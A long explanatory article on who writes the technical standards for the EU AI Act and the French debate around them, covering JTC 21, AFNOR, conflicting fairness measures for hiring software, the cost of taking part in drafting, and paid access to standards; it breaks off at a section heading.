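# Who writes the technical standards for the EU AI Act: the criticisms and the French debate

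## How the AI Act relies on privately written standards

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most AI systems. Its main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples. The provider of such a system is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

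The Act states these duties in general terms. Most of the technical detail is to come from standards written at the Commission's request by two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). Their members are the national standards bodies, including France's AFNOR. People argue about nearly every part of this arrangement, in France as well as in Brussels, but it is much older than the AI Act.

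### The method of 1985

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The European Commission described this "New Approach" in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Legislators put only "essential requirements" into the law and leave the technical details to European standards. Laws of this type cover machinery and medical devices. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that CEN, CENELEC or a third body, ETSI, writes at the Commission's request to support such a law.

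Under a 2012 regulation, the European Commission orders the standards, monitors the drafting and decides whether to accept the result, while the standards organisations write them. The Commission calls this writing a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It says it may check that the drafters followed EU law and that the content meets the legal requirements, but that if both are in order, it has no power to interfere with the technical substance.

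### One product, from legal requirement to sale

A company in Lyon might sell software that reads job applicants' CVs and scores each applicant. Under the AI Act, the company would have to, among other things, have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act gives little guidance on how to do this. A developer testing the scoring model would still want to know which groups to compare, what data to use and how to measure bias.

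To get such detail written, the Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal order stating what the standards must cover. The one in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", so that a company and an inspector checking the same thing can reach the same answer. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, but once they accept one, they must report their progress to the Commission regularly, every three months under the current request.

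JTC 21, the joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI, drafts the standards. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. The committee's working groups cover different subjects, and the one on "operational aspects" handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The members are experts from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. Four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers also follow the work. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. They attend meetings and explain the law to the experts, but they don't vote or write any of the text.

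JTC 21 can adopt international standards from ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC already had a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies would have been glad to reuse. However, the European Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed too much from those of the AI Act, so JTC 21 had to write a separate standard on quality management.

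When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. Each national standards body runs the consultation in its own country, and anyone with an interest may comment, including the Lyon company, a competitor, a trade union or an association of job seekers. The committee then works through the comments, and the national bodies formally vote on the final text. CEN and CENELEC loosened this last step for AI in October 2025. Under the exception, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents as temporary, a positive result at the enquiry is enough without a formal vote, and the comments from the enquiry are held for the next version of the standard.

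The Commission reviews the finished standard. For AI, it has chosen to use its own staff, mainly in its AI Office, instead of the outside consultants it can call on for such assessments. The reviewers use a checklist to assess whether the standard agrees with the legislation, whether the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether someone else could repeat the tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts that existed at the time. The European Commission reports that they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together.

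If the review goes well, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited there, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, so providers can see which requirements the presumption covers. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not cited gives no such presumption. The European Parliament or a member state can later lodge a formal objection to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

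The Act requires an independent "notified body" to assess some high-risk systems before sale, but not hiring software. According to a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that involve such bodies. So, as the last step, the Lyon company itself compares its software, documentation and procedures with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling. The market surveillance authorities can inspect its work later.

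### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

No law obliges the company to use a harmonised standard. It may meet the requirements another way, and a firm with an unusual product might have good reason to.

When an authority questions an AI system's compliance, a company that has followed a cited standard can point to it, and the authority must then show that the system still falls short of the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof onto public authorities. A company that has not followed such a standard must explain, without an agreed measure, why its method of looking for bias satisfies a broadly worded article. It would probably need more legal advice and carry more of the risk of being wrong.

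Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the codes of practice that the Commission has promoted for other parts of the Act give the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do. The Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. Manufacturers of certain regulated products containing AI have a further incentive to apply harmonised standards, because the laws on those products sometimes allow those who do to avoid using an outside assessor.

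French participants in the process saw this early. *Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA*, a report by AFNOR and the French AI sector association Hub France IA on workshops they held together, concludes that the details settled in harmonised standards will become, "de facto", the requirements of the regulation. The report bases this partly on the mistaken belief that notified bodies examine every high-risk system, but the conclusion also holds when companies assess themselves. A company that does so needs a benchmark at least as much as an outside assessor does, and the harmonised standard will usually be the only one with legal force behind it.

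### AFNOR and the French position

AFNOR, a private association with a public mission, is France's national standards body and the French member of CEN. Anyone in France who wants to take part in JTC 21 therefore normally goes through AFNOR. The Lyon company cannot join JTC 21 directly, so it participates through AFNOR's commission on AI, the French counterpart of the European committee.

Other countries have similar commissions. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a government data sheet, Luxembourg's had 28 delegates in July 2026, and membership gave them privileged access to the work of JTC 21 and its international equivalent. Each national commission discusses the European drafts and looks for a position its members can accept. JTC 21 depends on the commissions to do this. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, it asked national bodies to make sure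 their comments reflected a national consensus, and it advised public authorities to join the national commissions if they wanted early insight into the drafts.

AFNOR presents the French position at the European level in two ways. It appoints the French experts in JTC 21's working groups, who debate the wording of drafts line by line, and it submits France's comments and casts its vote when a draft reaches the national bodies. A French firm that wants to change a clause on bias testing therefore has to persuade the other members of the AFNOR commission or have an expert in the working group when it drafts the clause, and in practice it would want both.

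AFNOR hosts the French discussion of AI standards and also advocates for French industry at the European level. Under a publicly funded programme on trustworthy AI, the French government charged it with building a favourable environment of standards. That meant drawing up a national strategy, involving small firms, start-ups and researchers, and increasing French influence over the resulting standards. AFNOR published its roadmap in March 2021, before JTC 21 existed. When the workshops with Hub France IA began in October 2022, France was already leading European work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks. The two organisations say openly that the workshops were meant to mobilise enough people to defend French interests and to obtain standards that suit French companies.

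### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission sent its first standardisation request in May 2023, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, partly to match the Act's final text, and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date.

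Some of the delay was foreseeable. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had pointed out in 2024 that a standard rests on consensus among many stakeholders, and that creating one from scratch can take a long time. The subject was also new, and people writing standards for bias in hiring software had nothing like the decades of experience that engineers could draw on for machinery. The exception on the formal vote was one response to the delay. Another was to give drafting work to small groups, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from ETUC, the trade union confederation that helps to publish JTC 21's newsletter.

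EU legislators eventually postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, including hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The recitals give the late standards as a main reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

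One standard, EN 18286, has since completed the whole procedure. It sets out the quality management system that a provider must have, meaning the internal procedures and responsibilities it uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. The October 2025 exception would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote, but the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

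It was still the only one on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its note. JTC 21 has published other documents, including technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none of them gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. The standards that matter most to the Lyon company were all drafts in Portail Qualité's list of July 2026: risk management (prEN 18228, where "pr" marks a draft), bias (prEN 18283), datasets (prEN 18284), and the three parts of prEN 18229 on logging, transparency and human oversight. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the risk management draft was completed in December 2025 and then went to the Commission for comment before any public enquiry.

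The company can therefore organise its quality management around a cited standard today. For its bias tests and training data, it has the text of the Act and some drafts that may still change, and it has until 2 December 2027 to prepare. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires earlier, on 28 February 2027.

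## Whether technical standards can settle questions of fundamental rights

A harmonised standard for a machine might state how much heat or pressure a part must withstand. The AI Act relies on the same kind of standard to help protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The French law professor Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this unprecedented in EU product legislation of this type.

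The difficulty is greatest in two of the unfinished drafts, one on bias (prEN 18283) and one on risk management (prEN 18228). Before the Lyon company can test its hiring software for bias, it has to know what counts as unfair, and people disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with engineering.

### Equal errors or equal selection

Suppose, for example, that the software assesses 100 applicants in each of two groups, and that 50 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified for the job. A perfectly accurate system selects exactly those 80 people. Its error rate is zero in both groups, but it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. If the company instead has the software select 40 people from each group, the selection rates are equal, but the software rejects ten qualified people in group A and accepts ten unqualified people in group B.

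| | Selecting 50 from A and 30 from B | Selecting 40 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group selected | A 50%, B 30% | A 40%, B 40% |
| Qualified people rejected | A 0, B 0 | A 10, B 0 |
| Unqualified people accepted | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 10 |
| Qualified share of those selected | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 75% |

Specialists call equal selection rates "demographic parity". "Equalised odds" means that qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that unqualified people in one group have the same chance as unqualified people in the other. The first way of selecting satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, and the second does the reverse.

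Better software would not remove the conflict. Suppose the system selects a share *t* of the qualified people and a share *f* of the unqualified people in each group. It then selects 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* of group A and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of group B. The difference is 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*. The software would then select qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

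There are reasonable arguments for both outcomes. Selecting 50 and 30 treats every qualified person alike. But someone had to decide who was "qualified", and if the company based that on its managers' past hiring decisions, the figure of 30 may reflect prejudice. A compromise of 45 and 35 would narrow the gap to ten percentage points, but it would wrongly reject five people and wrongly accept five others, and arithmetic can't show whether a ten-point gap is fair.

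EU anti-discrimination law does not give a number either. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it, and the justification depends on the job, the criteria and the alternatives. Deliberately favouring group B to even out the figures would need its own justification. The drafters of a general standard cannot know these facts in advance.

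Gornet and Maxwell, two researchers at Télécom Paris, make roughly this argument in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024). They conclude that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to assess them. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Critics accused it of penalising African Americans by one measure of fairness, but it was fair by another.

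They also show how easily such a choice can be mistaken for a technical detail. The American standards institute NIST has published several measures of whether face recognition works equally well for different groups. Some compare the best-served group with the worst-served one, and a small change in the test can alter the result completely. Others average across groups, which is more stable, but a system that fails one group badly can then score as well as one that works decently for everybody.

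### How much risk to a right is acceptable

The draft on risk management raises the same question. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must reduce a high-risk AI system's remaining risks to an "acceptable" level. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, points out that the Act's notion of risk partly departs from earlier product law because it covers fundamental rights and EU values such as democracy, as well as health and safety.

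In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Maxwell's co-author Gornet (2025) examines what "acceptable" could mean here. She writes that the Commission's proposal leaned towards reducing risks as far as possible, whatever the cost, while Parliament's amendments would have let providers weigh costs against benefits. The final text requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". She expects the meaning of this phrase to depend in practice on the state of the art, of which technical standards are a large part.

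For a nuclear power plant, regulators estimate the probability of an accident, weigh it against the benefits and let the plant open if the risk is below a threshold. Doing the same for hiring software would mean deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants, or how large a gap between groups, society should accept. Gornet doubts that anyone can do this properly. Providers can only measure risks to rights indirectly, for example by using a statistical gap as a proxy for discrimination, and there is often too little data on small groups to see how they are affected. A threshold also gives providers no reason to reduce the risk further once they have met it, whereas courts normally want any interference with a right to be as small as possible.

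One could object that safety standards have always done this. A standard on fire resistance protects the right to life, yet it tolerates some risk of death. Gornet accepts the comparison, but answers that judges do not see a fire standard as an intrusion on their work, whereas they might see a standard on rights that way. This describes how judges may react but doesn't quite explain why they would be right. She takes a better reason from the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, who argue that safety risks can be observed and measured while rights are political constructs. People who argue over a fire standard agree on what a burn is, but in the hiring example they disagree about which of the two outcomes is the injury.

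### Standards that avoid the choice

Gornet and Maxwell still think standards on bias can be useful. A standard can define the various measures of fairness so that everyone calculates them in the same way. It can also set out how to run a risk management system or assess the effects on fundamental rights, and what skills the people responsible should have. But they would have regulators and judges, not standards, decide which definition of fairness suits a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable, and how to trade fairness against performance.

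They recognise that this is in tension with the presumption of conformity. A provider follows a harmonised standard to know that its product will pass, which creates pressure to set a pass mark. Like the researchers Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, they propose disclosure. In the example, the Lyon company would have to calculate and report every row of the table. An inspector could check the figures objectively, and the company could not advertise only the measure on which it does well. The company would still have to choose how to select people before any court had considered the matter, and Gornet admits that a court might later disagree with that choice.

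Her thesis also gives the most detailed account of what standards on fairness have done so far. By March 2025 she had found 42 such documents, published or in preparation, after searching across all organisations. Almost half came from ISO and only two from CEN and CENELEC, although the European bodies adopt many ISO texts. Most covered AI in general, and the few written for a particular field dealt with biometrics or health care. Only a few of the published ones were mainly about fairness. Several defined ways of measuring bias, but she found none that set a threshold. The guidance attached to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, tells an organisation to consider how bias affects fairness and "make adjustments as necessary".

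Gornet classified some of these documents from descriptions or previews because she could not access the full text, and the European standards for the AI Act were still drafts. Her survey is therefore better evidence of standard-setters' habits than of what prEN 18283 will contain. She explains that drafters use general wording because they lack the legitimacy to set thresholds on rights, the technology changes quickly, and such wording is easier to agree on and to comply with. The AI Act also encourages general wording by imposing identical requirements on software for hiring, education and medicine.

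A general standard lets the provider settle the question. If the Commission cites a standard that merely tells providers to choose a suitable measure of fairness, they get the presumption of conformity as well as the choice. Gornet warns that companies could follow such standards without changing what they do. Davis and Schmidt (2025) warn in *Standardised bias?* that CEN and CENELEC may write standards that are either too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values.

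Gornet proposes writing standards for particular sectors and technologies. Most EU product laws already work like this, with separate standards for toys and medical devices, for example. A standard for hiring software could name the groups to compare and the data to use, so the Lyon company would have much less to guess. Drafting it would also attract people who know recruitment, and perhaps more small firms.

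She lists the drawbacks herself. A language model used in schools, offices and courts might fall under several standards at once. JTC 21 would have to cover ten subjects for every sector, and start again whenever the Commission added a new use to the high-risk list. General standards that arrive first may also set definitions that fit some sectors badly. One committee member told her it was too late to change course.

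She argues in one chapter that standards should never decide the trade-off between fairness and performance, but suggests in a later one that sector standards could help settle such trade-offs, because some values matter more in some contexts. She does not fully resolve this difficulty. Narrowing the subject to recruitment makes the technical questions easier, but the choice between 50/30 and 40/40 is already about recruitment, and it is still a political choice.

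### Bringing rights experts into the committee

Ho-Dac, a volunteer expert in AFNOR's AI commission, argues that harmonised standards should take fundamental rights into account. The Act treats certain AI systems as high-risk largely because they may infringe rights, so a standard on reducing those risks must address rights to serve its purpose. Standard-setters therefore need people who understand EU fundamental rights. She does not see this as the legislator giving up its role, since harmonised standards exist to support the law and engineers can learn from them what the law requires.

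She wrote this in 2023 about the draft Act and a draft of the Commission's request, and regretted that neither explained how standards and rights should fit together. The Commission has since paid some attention to this. According to Davis and Schmidt, a January 2025 draft of the revised request told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection.

Most of the disagreement between Ho-Dac, who seems to want rights in the standards, and Gornet and Maxwell, who seem to want them out, disappears when one considers what a clause in the standard would do. All three accept that a standard on bias touches on rights whether or not its drafters want it to. Ho-Dac also takes the criticisms of the system seriously, noting that private rules can become part of EU law without democratic debate. Gornet and Maxwell agree that expertise on rights is necessary but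 doubt that it is enough.

A discrimination lawyer in the working group would notice that a rule requiring equal error rates could leave group B with far fewer jobs, and would probably get the drafters to require that providers report both figures. This would clearly improve the standard, but it would not give the lawyer or the committee the authority to decide that one of the two outcomes is lawful. Ho-Dac's argument therefore works well for clauses about how to look for harm, but much less well for a clause that sets how much harm is acceptable.

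### Moving the decision elsewhere

The AI Act already allows the Commission, rather than a private committee, to make the choice in four situations. Under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write common specifications if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline, deliver standards that do not match the request, or deliver standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

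Common specifications would also give governments more say. The Commission needs a favourable opinion from the member states before it can adopt them, whereas governments have no such vote on a harmonised standard. Parliament has no vote on common specifications either, and it complained during the negotiations that this kind of act weakens its scrutiny. Gornet cites Cantero Gamito and Marsden, who expect the discussions to be just as technocratic and closed, and who point out that the Commission is an executive body with no special legitimacy on rights. There is also little experience to go on, as Gornet found only three cases of common specifications across several EU product laws, all for medical devices. The AI Act presents them as an exceptional fallback and advises against using them when a delay is due to technical complexity.

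ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and BEUC, the European federation of consumer associations, would rather change the general law on standardisation. Their *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) proposes rewriting the 2012 regulation. They want to bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU Charter, and from dealing with matters that belong to employers and trade unions. They borrowed the idea partly from a German standard on the principles of standardisation.

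The proposal also covers how the legislation itself is written. A recital of the 2012 regulation states that legal requirements should be precise enough for standard-setters not to misread them. ANEC and BEUC want to make this binding and have the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an existing Commission body, check each bill for hidden delegation of lawmaking. They give the example of Article 10 of the draft AI Act, which told providers to examine their data for "possible biases" without defining bias. A new Standardisation Scrutiny Board, with experts from many disciplines, would help the Commission review finished drafts of standards.

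Putting the decision back in the law is the most democratic of these remedies, but it would be hard to apply. Many clauses would fall somewhere between an instruction to measure selection rates, which looks technical, and a clause accepting a gap of ten points, which interprets the right to equal treatment. ANEC and BEUC concede that standard-setting will never be fully shielded from social questions. Legislators may also have no better answer. Davis and Schmidt criticise the delegation but see good reasons for it: lawmakers cannot resolve every detail of a fast-moving technology, standards bodies can adapt more quickly, and companies gain legal certainty. They add that it is easier to criticise the choice than to find a solution within the Act.

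### The Commission's answer

The European Commission denies that it has handed over the protection of rights. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it says that it has control at every stage, from the request to the final review, and that Parliament and the member states can raise formal objections.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality-management duty, which is evidence that its review has some force. In 2024, Gornet and Maxwell worried that the Commission lacked the staff and technical means to check standards thoroughly. The trial review of all the drafts in February 2025 partly answers that concern, but only the review of a finished standard on bias will show whether officials are willing to reject one over a question of rights.

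Gornet and Maxwell write that Parliament and the member states have no veto over standards. A formal objection is a safeguard against a bad standard, but the Commission, rather than elected representatives, rules on it.

Under the Commission's own checklist, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements, and it is hard to do both. A draft could fail the first test if it lets the provider choose its measure of fairness, and the second if it makes that choice for the provider. Requiring providers to report several measures might satisfy both, since an inspector can verify the reporting without anyone declaring a particular gap lawful.

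A system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the AI Act. But as Gornet notes from other legal research, the Act leaves it to existing law to decide what counts as illegal discrimination, so a rejected job applicant could still sue an employer whose software followed every clause of the standard. This is another good point for the defenders, because it weakens the claim that standard-setters will have the final say on equality. They may still have the final say in most cases, because few applicants ever learn how software scored them, and fewer go to court.

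The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Meanwhile, it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. The postponed deadlines have given it more time, but it will face a harder decision when JTC 21 delivers the standards on bias and risk.

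## What it costs to take part and to read the standards: the view from France

The people who draft the bias standard will decide how much the Lyon company has to measure and report, and how much it may choose for itself. The company could join them, and in principle so could an association of job seekers. Both would have to put in a lot of time before they could influence the text, and would normally have to buy the finished standard.

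### Joining through AFNOR

National standards bodies such as AFNOR usually charge an annual membership fee, which the expert's employer pays. Academics and experts from small businesses are exempt, according to Gornet, who joined AFNOR in January 2023 to follow the work on AI. Some of the experts she later interviewed were entitled to the exemption but had trouble getting it. The EU-funded organisations for consumers and workers can send people directly to JTC 21 without joining a national body, but they cannot do this at ISO and IEC.

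The French have taken part in large numbers despite the cost. When Gornet analysed the membership list of JTC 21's working group on "foundational and societal aspects", France had 49 of the 218 names. Germany was second with 25. She describes the French delegation as varied, with ethicists and legal scholars as well as engineers.

But registration is a poor guide to who writes the standards. One expert told her that only about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups. Most of the others follow the emails, and some are there mainly to keep their employers informed. The fee exemption would get the Lyon company onto the mailing list, but the company would have to do far more work to influence a clause.

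### What the drafters told Gornet

Between April and October 2024, Gornet and a colleague interviewed 16 members of JTC 21, in sessions lasting from half an hour to three hours. They chose people from the main kinds of organisation on the list, including large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer bodies and public authorities. Interviews with 16 people chosen this way can identify obstacles but can't establish how common they are. Gornet also suspected that the interviewees were partly using her to promote their own positions, since the drafts could still be changed and a lot depended on them.

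Some experts reported spending two hours a week on the work, while for others it was a full-time job. The head of one small firm spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. At an assumed €60 an hour, that time is worth €18,000 a year, which a fee exemption would not reduce. Experts who also followed the parallel committee at ISO and IEC could spend eleven hours a week in meetings, some of them late at night because that committee's secretariat is in the United States.

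Newcomers also have to learn how the system works. People talk in acronyms and document numbers, and the rules and vocabulary differ between ISO and CEN. One expert's first draft at ISO came back with hundreds of comments on grammar and formatting. Anyone who misses a few meetings can lose track of the discussion, and some people give up after the first one. Long-standing industry experts defended the procedures as the product of years of refinement. The procedures may well keep the work orderly and suit people who do it all week, but they can be too much for someone who has only an afternoon.

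The standards bodies do not pay the experts. Large companies make the work part of an employee's job and cover the travel, and consumer associations and trade unions receive funding to take part. Public researchers get no extra money and have to convince their universities that the time is well spent. They also can't count a standard as a publication, because standards are anonymous. One academic wanted contributors' names printed on the standards, but the head of a small firm objected that a standard should represent a whole sector, not individuals.

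The EU offers some help through StandICT, which gives grants to experts who work on digital standards. One interviewee said the money was "not much" but welcomed it. Another complained that a few dozen people shared the grants for all digital technologies, that the assessors did not always understand the committees, and that experienced experts had to reapply each time and were often turned down.

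Large companies can also send teams. Many have a head of standardisation who sets objectives and a voting strategy, and one interviewee's company employed specialists who worked only on standardisation and could consult its engineers. Academics often take part alone. Civil-society groups have some coordination but few people, so they concentrate on a handful of drafts, such as those on risk management and conformity assessment.

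A small firm can still benefit from taking part. The one that spent 300 hours a year had become known in its field and was selling advice to much larger companies on how to comply with the standards it was helping to write. But taking part mainly benefits firms that sell such advice or whose product happens to fit a definition they helped to draft. If the Lyon company got a clearer clause on bias testing, its competitors would benefit just as much without having spent the 300 hours.

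Cost does not explain every absence from standards work. Several interviewees were exasperated with large European companies that could easily afford to take part but saw no return within the next quarter or year. Grants and exemptions will not do much to bring these companies in. One interviewee said that companies in Germany take standards more seriously than those in France.

### Bringing in the start-ups

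The French government put €1.2 million into the AI standards programme that AFNOR leads. AFNOR then formed a partnership with France Digitale, an association of more than 1,800 start-ups and investors. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that very few start-ups had sat on the committees until then. The partnership gave the association itself a way into AFNOR's AI commission. This is a sensible way to share the cost, since one person can follow the drafts for hundreds of firms. France Digitale's managing director, Maya Noël, expected the new rules and standards to bring extra costs and warned against underestimating the burden on the smallest companies.

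AFNOR and Hub France IA ran workshops to reach firms directly. Two introductory sessions in the summer of 2022 drew 73 and 39 people. Nine more sessions between October 2022 and April 2023 had a total attendance of 251, ranging from 46 people at the launch meeting to 10 at a session on risk in banking. The organisers counted attendances, so anyone who came to five sessions is counted five times. Their report gives no figure for the firms that went on to join the commission.

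They learned from the participants that companies, especially start-ups and small firms, had not set aside the resources to understand the coming requirements. The report attributes this to the cost of following the work continuously. AFNOR and Hub France IA recommended that criteria for trustworthy AI include measures that small firms can apply. The workshops gave small firms a place to explain their difficulties, but there is little evidence that the workshops brought many of these firms into the drafting.

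### Standards as industrial power

The committee that steers French standardisation, attached to AFNOR, has since drawn up a national plan, the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*. In the foreword, Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate for industry, writes that whoever writes the standards shapes the markets. For AI, France plans to take an active part in JTC 21 and in its ISO and IEC counterpart. It wants standards that cover transparency, risk management and fundamental rights, while making compliance easier for companies and French AI more competitive.

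The strategy addresses the cost of taking part by promising small firms simpler and fairer access to standards, and state support for standards work, notably through the research tax credit. It also encourages companies to treat this work as part of a career, partly because many of the current experts are close to retirement. The tax credit would help a company with a research budget but would be of little use to an association of job seekers.

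France also wants to be able to produce a standard in no more than twelve months by 2030, without making the process less inclusive. Gornet's interviews suggest this will be hard. One expert said the workload had already grown since the Commission's request, and people who do the work in their spare time are the first to drop out when meetings multiply. But another interviewee put the usual commitment at three years or more, so a shorter project might suit a small firm better if the total hours fell too.

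Ho-Dac wants more French participants for a different reason. In *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of the French association for AI (AfIA), she urged researchers to join the working groups because the standards are supposed to protect fundamental rights and European values, and most of the groups' members came from large technology companies. France Digitale, the government and Ho-Dac could all support a bigger French delegation, but they would not necessarily send the same people. A much larger delegation could help French industry a great deal without adding anyone who knows discrimination law.

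### Paying for the finished text

Even those who write a standard have to pay to read the final version. An industry expert complained to Gornet that a company can pay its membership fee, send people at its own expense, be the main contributor to a standard and still have to buy it. AI suppliers at the French workshops said that small organisations would struggle to afford to buy and apply standards. Small firms also found it hard to work out which standards they needed, and the Lyon company will need several.

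A rejected applicant might also want to read the bias standard, to see which tests the company should have carried out. *Où va la normalisation ?*, a French Senate report, describes the status of standards as paradoxical because people have to pay for them and nobody has to follow them, yet professionals apply them widely. The EU's Court of Justice has had to consider whether this is acceptable for harmonised standards.

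In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. This made it harder to justify charging for them, since people can normally read the law without paying, but it did not make the standards free.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for four harmonised standards under the EU's rules on public access to documents. The Commission refused. The rules let an institution withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It found such an interest, partly because people may need a harmonised standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

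The ruling required the Commission to disclose only the four standards. As CEN and CENELEC have pointed out, the Court did not abolish the copyright in harmonised standards. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission must publish all of these standards or only disclose them on request. In September 2024 the Commission chose disclosure on request for every standard cited in the Official Journal. Anyone could apply for a particular standard and, if the Commission agreed, read it on an online platform.

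Under that arrangement, the rejected applicant could ask to see EN 18286 on quality management, but not yet the draft on bias. Reading on a screen would probably be enough for someone checking a single requirement. It would be much less convenient for the Lyon company, whose developers would need the text at hand for months, so the company would probably still buy a copy.

ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. They argue that the ruling covers European harmonised standards and not international ones, and that disclosure violates their right to property and seriously harms their commercial interests. The case was still pending when Gornet updated her thesis in March 2025. It could affect many standards, because 28% of the documents that CEN offers for citation come from ISO, and 69% of CENELEC's come from IEC. It affects the AI Act less for now, since JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 itself.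 But one of Gornet's interviewees said that European AI standards have to follow the definitions in an international standard on AI terminology, so a reader may need that document too.

### The French rule on free access

French law has a more generous rule, but it covers far fewer standards. Article 17 of the *Décret no 2009-697 du 16 juin 2009 relatif à la normalisation* lets anyone read mandatory standards free of charge on AFNOR's website. In 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied the rule to an order by the environment minister. According to a summary of the decision by DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2017), a regional environment authority, a minister must make sure that people can read a standard for free before making it mandatory.

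The rule does not help with the AI Act, because harmonised standards are officially voluntary. The test in French law is whether the authorities have made a standard compulsory, while the EU's judges have looked at a standard's practical effects. The second test is more realistic, since the Lyon company would find the bias standard hard to avoid.

French law is more open while a standard is being drafted. The public works federation FNTP (2009) explained that interested parties can read drafts free online in French during the public enquiry. The Lyon company could therefore read the draft on bias free when AFNOR opens the consultation, but might have to buy the final version later.

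According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, users could read the mandatory standards on screen for free but could not download or print them. Its sponsors wanted to allow free downloads and argued that this would not threaten AFNOR's business model, because mandatory standards made up less than 1% of its collection.

### Who would pay instead

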